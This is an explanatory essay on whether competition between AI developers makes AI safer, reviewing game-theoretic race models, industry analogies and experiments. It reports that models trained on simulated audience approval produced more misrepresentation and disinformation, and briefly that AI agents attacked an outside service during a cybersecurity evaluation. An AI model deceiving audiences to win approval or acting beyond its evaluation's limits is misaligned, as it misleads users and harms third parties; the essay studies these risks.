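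The provider's incentives are weaker. Its safety work helps all the agencies, so the work is worth more when there are more of them, but the provider receives only part of that value through its fees. Suppose the provider has the same bargaining power as each agency and ρ = 0.5. As long as the agencies still do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that a provider charging a flat subscription does a quarter as much safety work as would be best for the industry. If it charges by the token, as developers usually charge businesses, and serves the five agencies in the table, it does about an eighth as much. A token fee raises an agency's cost on each sale and makes it less competitive, so the provider can capture less of the benefit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more safety work, but they can't do so because each negotiates with the provider separately.

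The agencies in this model compete, but the AI developer has no rival. Tsoy discusses rival developers only briefly, arguing that if customers find it costly to switch, competition between developers lowers the fees developers charge but doesn't change what anyone spends on safety. This follows from his assumption that a rival affects only the deal an agency could get elsewhere. Developers in his model can't win customers by having the safest AI or lose them by taking longer over safety tests. His results therefore give much stronger support to the claim that competition makes AI applications safer than to the claim that it makes frontier models safer.

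He also leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only accidents that cost the agency money. If nobody traces the harm back to the agency, the incentive disappears.

### Safety research that rivals can copy

Another kind of safety work is a large research project that a company pays for once and can then apply to everything it sells. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviewed the economic literature on how competition affects such spending. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer. He separates accidents that harm a product's customers from accidents that harm other people. Customers who know about a danger will pay less for the product, so companies already have a financial reason to prevent accidents that harm customers, and legal liability adds less to that incentive.

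Research is more vulnerable to competition because a company must pay for it before making any sales, and more rivals usually mean fewer sales for each company. In the Cournot market, for example, a study that reduced accident costs by 0.50 on every unit sold would raise a single seller's profit by 2.31, before subtracting the study's cost. With five sellers, it would raise the profit of the company that paid for it by 1.42 if the others could not copy the result, and by only 0.26 if they all could. If the study cost 1, the single seller would pay for it, and so would one of five sellers if it could keep the results secret, but none of the five would if the results were public.

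Everyone is safer if a developer publishes its best safety methods, but publishing also removes much of the commercial reason to develop them. Keeping them secret gives the developer more reason to invest but leaves its rivals' customers less protected. Trout expects this problem to be worst for rare disasters. Frequent small accidents show up in a company's accounts every month, while research on a disaster that may never happen competes for funding with projects that would bring in customers next year. Much of the harm from such a disaster would also fall on people who never bought the product, so the market would price the risk even less reliably.

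The findings in the literature Trout reviews are mixed. When products are close substitutes, companies may compete so hard on safety that they take more care than is efficient. When products are very different, each company behaves more like a monopolist and takes too little care. A good reputation can partly make up for what buyers don't know, but it becomes less effective as the number of competitors grows. The only fairly consistent result is that companies take less care when buyers know less about safety.

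### What happens when the audience cannot check

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences that could not easily check the models' claims. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

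For every item, the model wrote two versions of a message. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each read both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o then compared the messages with the original material and flagged the harmful ones.

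The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
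| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as made of soft silicone, although the product listing didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it put the death toll at 80, while the news story had reported at least 78. But most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama spread less disinformation on social media after training.

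The connection between winning and deceiving is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Qwen trained with text feedback beat its untrained version in only 50.5% of sales comparisons, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose by 40%. Llama won 55.9%, and its rate rose by 14%. If deception won customers, one would expect Llama's rate to have risen more than Qwen's.

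El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56%). The gain in persuasion therefore carried over to people, but the test did not establish that they preferred the false pitches to the true ones.

No companies competed in this experiment. The audience chose between two messages and never received the product, so it could not return a bad watch case or warn anyone else. Real sellers face returns and warnings, which should make deception less profitable. A monopolist that trained its model to please an audience could get the same result. The experiment is better evidence about the effects of training models on approval than about how many developers there should be. But competition for users gives every developer a reason to train on approval, and users often ask a chatbot questions because they don't know the answers,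 so they may approve of wrong ones.

In the sales task, the shopkeeper buys the AI. A more persuasive model benefits the shopkeeper, but its made-up claims harm the shopkeeper's customers.

### What other industries suggest

Economists have studied several industries in which buyers can see only some aspects of quality. Their findings support a rough rule that competition improves the aspects buyers can see and may worsen those they can't, with some important exceptions.

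English hospitals provide the closest test of this question. In the 1990s, the National Health Service made hospitals compete for contracts with the public bodies that paid for treatment. The two sides negotiated prices, and buyers had little information about how well patients did. Propper, Burgess and Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that hospitals facing more competition reduced waiting times, which buyers could see, but more of their heart-attack patients died. In 2006, the government let patients choose their hospital and gave hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper found in *Death by Market Power* (2013) that death rates then fell where patients had more hospitals to choose from, and that costs did not rise.

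Patients could learn more about hospitals than the earlier buyers could, but hospitals could also no longer win business by being cheaper, so the comparison doesn't prove that information made the difference. AI developers compete on price as well as quality, as hospitals did in the 1990s, and their customers can compare speed and benchmark scores much more easily than how often a model misleads its user. A company that had to cut costs could therefore cut the testing that its customers never see. The analogy with hospitals is weaker for a business that uses a model thousands of times a day, because it can measure the model's errors in a way that a heart-attack patient cannot measure a hospital's.

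Competition can weaken safety checks even when customers know what they are getting. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests by private garages and found that garages with more competitors passed more cars. Customers wanted a pass, and a strict garage risked losing them to a lenient one, while other people breathed the exhaust. Better information would not have helped, because customers already knew what they were getting. Some AI customers also want a model that refuses fewer requests, including requests that a careful developer would refuse. Outside safety testers are an even closer parallel to the garages if developers can choose and pay them.

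Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, compete to publish first because whoever does so gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that the most promising proteins attracted more competition, and that researchers finished those projects sooner but did worse work on them. Researchers gained more from being first than from being careful, even though other scientists could check the quality against standard measures. The effect was smaller among researchers at publicly funded centres who had less to gain from publishing first. AI developers also gain from being first, but paying customers can abandon a poor product faster than a journal can penalize a poor protein structure.

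The evidence from banking is divided. Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that American banks took more risk after competition eroded their profits, because they had less to lose by failing. Depositors did little to restrain them because the government insured their deposits. Boyd and De Nicoló replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that banks with market power charge higher interest, which pushes borrowers into riskier projects, so competition can make banks safer. Keeley's argument applies fairly directly to AI, because a developer that expects large profits for many years has a reason to avoid an accident that would end those profits. Boyd and De Nicoló's argument depends on borrowers, who have no obvious counterpart among AI customers.

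Research on pollution, which mostly harms people other than the polluters' customers, is also mixed. Trout cites a 1986 study that found more concentrated industries spent more on pollution control, and later work that contradicts it.

American airlines are the most encouraging case. In 1978 Congress deregulated fares and routes but left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of safety rules. Inflation-adjusted fares fell, many more people flew, and the rate of fatal accidents kept falling. Passengers cannot inspect an engine, so they depended on a regulator to do it for them. Financial pressure still mattered. Trout cites a 1990 study by Rose that linked airlines' low profits to worse safety. An AI developer that is losing money might be under similar pressure.

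The comparison with airlines has two limits. By 1978, regulators had decades of crash investigations to learn from and knew fairly well what made an aircraft safe, but nobody knows as much about what makes frontier AI safe. Airlines also mostly competed to run a known technology more cheaply, while AI developers compete to build systems that nobody has operated before. The comparison therefore fits companies that host existing models better than companies that train new ones.

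Buyers can also learn how safe a product is without a government inspector. American car insurers jointly pay for an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Trout explains that insurers were well placed to do this because a few large companies can cooperate more easily than millions of drivers, and because buyers trust insurers more than carmakers to report on car safety. Once buyers can compare ratings, a manufacturer can win customers by building a safer car. AI developers could compete in the same way to reduce dangers that customers want to avoid and that tests can measure before release.

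## Why might competition raise the risk of a catastrophe?

Safety ratings would do less to prevent an AI catastrophe than crash-test ratings do to protect car buyers, because a customer who switches to a more careful AI developer still faces the danger from everyone else's models. Theorists have therefore studied what the companies gain and lose by hurrying. Their models often give a company two reasons to hurry: it wins a prize if it finishes ahead of its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Almost all the numbers in this literature come from assumptions rather than observed behavior.

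### The first formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the first formal model of a race to build powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

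Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

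s = μ/(en)

The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. If there are two teams (n = 2) and both e and μ equal 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of a disaster is 50%. If the teams mind each other's victory only half as much (e = 0.5), they take every precaution and the chance falls to zero.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their competitors. The table shows the chance of a disaster for two teams with e = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

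| Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. AI developers have only partial knowledge of their rivals' capabilities, because they can compare released models but not the ones that rivals keep for internal use.

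The result depends on precautions slowing developers down. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected, on a page titled *ai arms race*, that developers need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. In the formula, if a unit of safety reduced speed by only 0.8 units because it also improved the product, the 50% chance of a disaster in the example would drop to 37.5%. If it reduced speed by half a unit, the chance would fall to zero. Some safety work probably does improve the product enough to make up for the lost speed. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and also easier to control. But two months of testing for a disaster that may never happen would not improve the product in any way a customer would notice, so the objection is weakest for the rare, severe harms that worry safety researchers most.

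### The price of one month's delay

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, speed only helps a company beat a rival. But a company may also hurry because it wants its profits sooner, and it may hurry too much even if nobody is competing for a prize, because others share the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan separates this incentive from the wish to win.

His model covers the "takeoff period", from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Each month of using a model carries some danger, and so does training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers, and its lessons carry over to later models.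 In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of ability by 64%. A slower company has therefore done more safety research by the time it reaches each level, but it also spends longer there.

The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A catastrophe at any company destroys all the companies. If none occurs, each company keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership.

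| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing companies | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate, or how much value a company loses by waiting a month for its payoff | 0.25% |
| κ | Contest sensitivity: each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by exp(κ) | 0.075 |
| π | The prize as a share of everything the companies stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
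| V | Reduction in cumulative hazard if every company arrives a month later | Varies with speed |

If κ is 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds by about 2.5. Suppose one of three tied companies considers arriving a month later while its rivals keep to their schedules.

1. The company produces only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so by waiting alone it removes V/N. This raises the expected value of its own stake by the same proportion. Its rivals' stakes become safer too, but it doesn't count that benefit.

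2. It receives its payoff a month later, which costs it r.

3. Its chance of winning the prize falls by κ(N − 1)/N², from 33.3% to about 31.7%. That is 5% of its expected prize, and the prize makes up half of what it stands to gain, so the loss is 2.5% of its stake. In symbols, the loss is κ(N − 1)π/N.

The company accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

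V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the threshold that a month of delay has to meet. In the baseline, it is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

Under a common rule, all the companies wait together. Their order of arrival doesn't change, so no company's odds get worse, and the hazard falls by the whole of V. Discounting is then the only reason not to wait, so the companies accept a month's delay if V is at least r, which is 0.25%. If the chance of a catastrophe is 75%, a hurdle of 8.3% means racing companies refuse a month's delay unless a delay by everyone would bring that chance below about 73%. Under a common rule, a cut to 74.94% would be enough.

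Ignoring the danger to rivals, which Gan calls the hazard externality, adds (N − 1)r, or 0.5%, to the gap between the two hurdles, and the contest for the prize adds the other 7.5%. Both parts grow with the number of companies in this version of the model. The next table shows the effect of removing one incentive or both. The 37 months are calculated from his formula for arrival dates.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of a catastrophe |
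|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only, no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on the order in which one removes the incentives. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest lowers the chance by only 27 points, or 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the incentives multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the hazard acts as if all its reasons to hurry, including the prize, were three times as strong. There is therefore no single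 right way to divide the result between the incentives.

### What Gan assumed

None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, and chose the κ that makes them do so. The 8.3% hurdle therefore restates his assumption that companies race hard and isn't evidence that they do. The algebra is more robust than the numbers, because for any positive discount rate and any prize that rewards speed, a racing company requires a larger cut in hazard to accept a delay than a common rule would require for the same delay.

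The common rule in the table is best for the three companies, but not necessarily for everyone. The model excludes consumer surplus, such as the benefit to patients who might wait an extra 51 months for a treatment, and including it would favour going faster. It also excludes deaths and other losses outside the companies, and including those would favour going slower.

Gan's framework also omits revenue from customers. A company that moved computing power from research to customers would earn more from its current model, which would make slowing down less costly. But a company that fell behind would soon be selling a worse model than its competitors. The framework can't show which effect is larger.

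A less extreme rule reduces the risk less. If the companies may delay arrival by no more than a year, the best common rule gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% chance of a catastrophe. Better safety research also helps, but the companies offset part of the gain by racing faster. When Gan assumes that safety research is a quarter more productive, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to their old speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

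### If the danger is smaller

Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan also reports a case in which racing carries a 25% chance of a catastrophe. This figure is also an assumed input, taken from a group of forecasters' 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. A common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8%, and by his formula the takeoff period would last about 48 months. The racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, nearly seven times the hurdle under a common rule rather than 33 times. The contest also accounts for less of the gap, 44% on average over the two orders of removal.

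Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5% to 10%. These estimates don't assume a rapid takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable with Gan's figures, but they fall in a range where his calibration fails. Below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes the companies spend exactly half their computing power on capability research, because a month of delay removes so little hazard that they would spend more than half even if arriving first won them nothing. The companies would still race, but a common rule would reduce the risk by less. If racing carried a 5% chance of a catastrophe, the rule could remove at most five percentage points, and buyers would still have to wait.

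The case for delay also depends on researchers learning something useful in the meantime. If they learned nothing from safety research, each extra month would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous models, and in Gan's model companies would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Bengio and colleagues describe some of the risks as uncertain but possibly severe, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between 75%, 25% and 5%.

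### Racing towards an expected loss

Companies may race even when they expect success to do them more harm than good. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, once the market passes a critical size, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

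In a simple example with invented numbers, two companies each value winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000. Whoever builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if both race, each is equally likely to build it first. Losing a race that ends safely is worth 0. The table gives one company's expected payoff.

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | −160 | −120 |
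| Company stops | −200 | 0 |

If the rival races, the company should race too, since racing gives it −160 and stopping gives it −200. Both companies then expect a large loss that they could have avoided if both had stopped. This helps explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they ask for rules that would bind everyone. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such requests need not be purely public-spirited, because a common rule also relieves a company of the pressure to keep up.

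The example also shows that the race isn't inevitable. If the rival stops, the company should stop too, because 0 is better than −120. It is therefore stable for both to race or for both to stop, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each company would do better by racing whatever its rival did, even though both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post mainly about the United States and China, uses this distinction to argue that an agreement to pause could hold. Stopping is the best reply to a rival that stops if the chance of a catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a catastrophe. In the example, that threshold is about 9%. Between about 5% and 9%, the same companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, so a smaller danger can make restraint harder to sustain.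 Below about 5%, both expect to gain more from racing each other than from stopping together.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states, assuming that a race to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing becomes each state's best choice if it considers losing control of AI bad enough. The temptation to race is strongest when the two states are almost level, and it weakens when winning brings a smaller advantage. Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because more people now fear a loss of control, but they see little room for one at present.

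Whether companies race may also depend on how far their AI has outpaced safety research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change speed at any moment. When the companies are equally advanced, they pause if their AI is only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, but race if it is far ahead. In the model, the hazard rises less steeply as this gap widens, so companies have less to gain by slowing down when the gap is already large.

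The results of all these models depend heavily on how much the danger falls when a single company stops. The example assumed that it stays at 20%. If it fell below 16%, because the remaining company felt less hurried, the company that left would be better off even if its rival kept racing. In Gan's model, one company's restraint lowers the danger somewhat, but far less than a common rule does.

### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

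One might expect companies to become careful once the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. In his model, two rivals can each launch a powerful AI. The first to launch pays a cost I, and the AI turns out to be safe with probability q. If it is safe, its value A goes mostly to the leader, and the follower gets a share S. If it isn't, each of them loses D. The payoffs are

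leader: (1 − S)qA − (1 − q)D − I

follower: SqA − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever A is greater than I/((1 − 2S)q), however large D is. But a launch has a positive expected value only if A is greater than (I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − S)q).

Suppose that I = 10, q = 0.8, D = 1,000 and the follower gets nothing. Each rival then wants to launch first once the AI is worth 12.5, although launching is worthwhile in itself only from 262.5. If the catastrophe becomes twice as bad, the second figure rises to 512.5 and the first stays at 12.5. Tan calls the zone in between the "suicide region", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. (His third proposition prints the difference between the thresholds with its sign reversed, but the result holds.)

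The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one rival holds back, the other launches immediately and no more safely. If the other would instead test for longer and launch with q = 0.85, holding back lowers the risk, and the leader's threshold rises from 12.5 to 75. Doubling D raises the threshold further, to 137.5, so a worse catastrophe does deter the leader in this case.

Beliefs about safety can also push a company to launch sooner. If a company thinks its own AI has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, it should launch first even if the AI is commercially worthless, and the worse a catastrophe would be, the more eager it is to do so. Tan sees this reasoning in Amodei's, Musk's and Altman's explanations of why they build frontier models. If two companies each believe they are the more careful one, both would hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

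*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) begins with the Manhattan Project, an earlier race in which the danger was shared. Some of the project's physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the result depended on whether the physicists had chosen the right model.

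In his own model, each player decides how much freedom to give its technology. More freedom makes the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if any player exceeds an unknown threshold. The danger depends only on the most reckless player. A more careful player gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the players end up with the same limits, and whoever cares most about winning determines how loose they are.

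For two players, if the danger rises in proportion to the freedom they allow, the chance of a catastrophe in the best equilibrium is

1 / (1 + 4(1 + w/2)/(αw))

unless the technology's maximum danger is lower than that. Here w is the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how much a stronger technology improves the odds of winning. The table gives some results.

| Effect of a 1% stronger technology on the odds of winning | Prize worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe | Prize worth a hundredth |
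|---|---|---|
| Odds rise by 3% (α = 3) | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Odds rise by 35% (α = 30) | 42% | 6.9% |

The players end up with a 42% chance of catastrophe, though neither would accept that risk even in exchange for certain victory. Making the catastrophe ten times worse relative to the prize cuts the chance to 6.9%, whereas in Tan's model it wouldn't affect the decision to launch. The models differ because Polborn's players raise the danger when they loosen their limits, while Tan's only decide which of them will cause a catastrophe that is equally likely either way. Unusually, adding rivals beyond two reduces recklessness if the prize isn't too large. Even so, Polborn's players drop every restriction if a small advantage is decisive enough, however much they fear a catastrophe.

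It is hard to say which model fits AI better. Polborn's seems closer to the months before a release, when a developer is still choosing how much to test and what to allow. Tan's fits a company that is sure its rival will launch tomorrow. Companies often know little about how close their rivals are, so they could follow the reasoning in Tan's model when their situation is closer to Polborn's.

### When second place pays

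Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. The AI market hasn't looked like that so far, since the lead on OpenRouter changed hands several times in 2025. If the follower also earns well, companies have less reason to cut their tests short.

Weakening the prize for speed makes a large difference in Gan's model. With κ at half its baseline value, the three companies spend 8% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, the takeoff period lasts 29 months, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. With κ doubled, they spend as much on capability research as the model allows, the takeoff period lasts less than 15 months, and the chance of a catastrophe rises to 81%. In the numerical example based on Tan's formulas, the suicide region disappears only when the follower gets about 49% of the AI's value. A larger reward for second place therefore reduces the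 danger, but removing it takes nearly equal shares.

Past turnover may also be a poor guide to a period in which AI does much of the research. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated two rival economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some simulations, the follower copies and invests until the lead fades, while in others even a modest lead grows into lasting dominance. The lead can grow this way even without self-improving AI, because wider use of a model generates data for improving it and profits that pay for more hardware. The simulations cover national economies and assume that nobody loses control of AI, so they provide little evidence about how dangerous such a race would be.

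*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the idea that the first developer to reach AGI wins everything. A developer that built a controllable AGI would still have to deal with misuse and other later dangers, so being first might gain it less than racers imagine. But companies will still race if they wrongly believe that the winner takes everything.

### How people behave in a race

Experiments can at least test whether people respond to competition as they do in the models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The setback affected only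 the player who had taken the risk, so the game did not include a danger shared by both players.

The main predictions failed. Players took as many risks when the chance of a setback could reach 90% as when it could reach only 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 338 participants' decisions, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high right after the other player made one.

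The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that players who are behind tend to take more risks. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers found both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so neither should be relied on until the experiment is repeated. If copying does prove to be the stronger habit, it could spread caution as well as risk-taking, because players were also more likely to switch to the safe option after their opponent had chosen it.

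## Do rival AI companies ever hold back?

The players in that experiment could only choose a safe or an unsafe step. AI companies can work at any speed, watch their rivals for years and change course, so they have more ways to restrain each other. Some of their leaders say they would like to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed but thought it would be very hard to get an enforceable deal. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard if both men want it.

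### How dangerous must a race be before companies slow down?

The same two economists give a fuller answer in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do. A catastrophe becomes possible only once the more advanced company's AI exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. It would end both companies' profits for good.

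A company that races raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both race, both profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety knowledge instead, profits grow at only g(α − β), but the companies avoid the hazard. In the simplest version the hazard is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge. Restraint then costs each company (1 − g)(α − β) in yearly growth and saves it λ in yearly risk, so both do better restrained when

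λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the speed of a race (g = 0.5) and racing makes both companies' profits grow 4% a year. If they slow down to match safety knowledge, their profits grow only 2% a year. Both companies are therefore better off holding back if the hazard of racing is above 2% a year.

The companies' actual choices also depend on α and β separately. The table assumes that α is 10%, β is 6% and the companies discount future profits at 10% a year. Its values, calculated from the paper's formulas, are multiples of a company's current yearly profit.

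| Hazard of racing, per year | Value if both race | Value if both keep pace with safety | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 3% | 11.1 | 12.5 | Racing or restraint |
| 6% | 8.3 | 12.5 | Restraint only |

At a hazard of 1%, each company can secure at least 14.3 by racing, whatever its rival does, so neither will settle for 12.5.

At a 3% hazard, both companies would prefer mutual restraint, but they might still race. If one slows down while its rival races, it falls behind, and the rival's AI still creates the whole 3% hazard. The slower company's profit shrinks by 1% a year, and its value drops to 7.1, compared with 11.1 if it had raced. Each company therefore does best by copying its rival, as in the previous section's stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that an agreement would need little enforcement if each side could be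 sure the other was complying. The main difficulty would be verifying compliance and reassuring each side.

Once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 5% here, a company slightly ahead gains by waiting at the safe level even if its rival never slows down. Until the rival catches up, the leader gives up 5% a year in growth and avoids a 6% hazard, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Companies already far ahead of safety knowledge may still race, so the word "only" in the table applies just to those that start level with it.

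In the middle range, a company may lose little by trying restraint. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival won't slow down, and goes back to racing. The attempt lowers the company's value by about 1.5%.

Faster safety research also makes restraint easier, since companies that keep pace with it give up less growth. If g rose to 0.75 in the example, the two cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2.5%, and restraint would be the only outcome at a hazard of 3%. This is a useful argument for funding safety research, but it holds only if safety knowledge advances at the same speed whether or not the companies slow down. If researchers need stronger models to learn from, as Amodei's argument about earlier pauses suggests, a pause would also slow safety research, and companies that held back would give up more growth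 than the model implies.

The companies in the model care only about their own profits. Executives who also worried about the rest of the world would slow down at a lower level of hazard. Nobody knows the real hazard well enough to say which row of the table describes the industry.

### What rivals can see

The table assumes that each company sees its rival's speed at once, which is impossible in practice because companies use models internally before deploying them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A company can then secretly break an understanding with its rival and race for the length of the lag. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the first company has a lead that the rival cannot close. With a lag of six months and g = 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed work.

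Restraint can survive a longer lag when the companies gain more from it. In the example, restraint at a hazard of 3% a year can hold for any lag up to 4.8 years, because both companies would lose a lot if it broke down. At 2.2%, it can hold only up to about ten months. These limits are long because profits in the example change slowly. If profits, hazard and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the limits would be just under six months and about one month. The companies could still race at any lag.

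In the model, a hidden AI does no harm until its developer deploys it. However, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a developer can cause harm outside the company before any customer uses its AI. If secret work is dangerous from the start, developers have less reason to cheat, because they face the danger before they earn anything from cheating. But outsiders would also face a danger they couldn't see.

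The two economists suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an independent evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, follow their internal research. A company might accept this out of self-interest, because it would benefit if its rival held back, and the rival would otherwise be afraid to do so.

Faster news does not always help, however. It does in *Racing to Ruin*, which assumes that a company that stops can never restart, that the danger comes only from building more capable AI, and that news of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay. If the news were instant, each company would stop once the danger outweighed the profit from going further, because it would know that its rival would see it stop and then prefer to stop too. Tan reaches the opposite result because he assumes that the rival launches anyway.

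Delays create two problems. When news travels slowly enough, neither company gains by stopping first, and both may race until the catastrophe happens. When news travels faster, each company is tempted to keep going until it hears that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival would never stop. In their numerical example, each company thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. The example is extreme, because if its rates are taken as yearly, continuing to race brings a 63% chance of catastrophe within twelve months.

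- If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average, both companies stopping on an agreed day is one possible outcome.
- If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, they race, because each would rather wait for confirmation.
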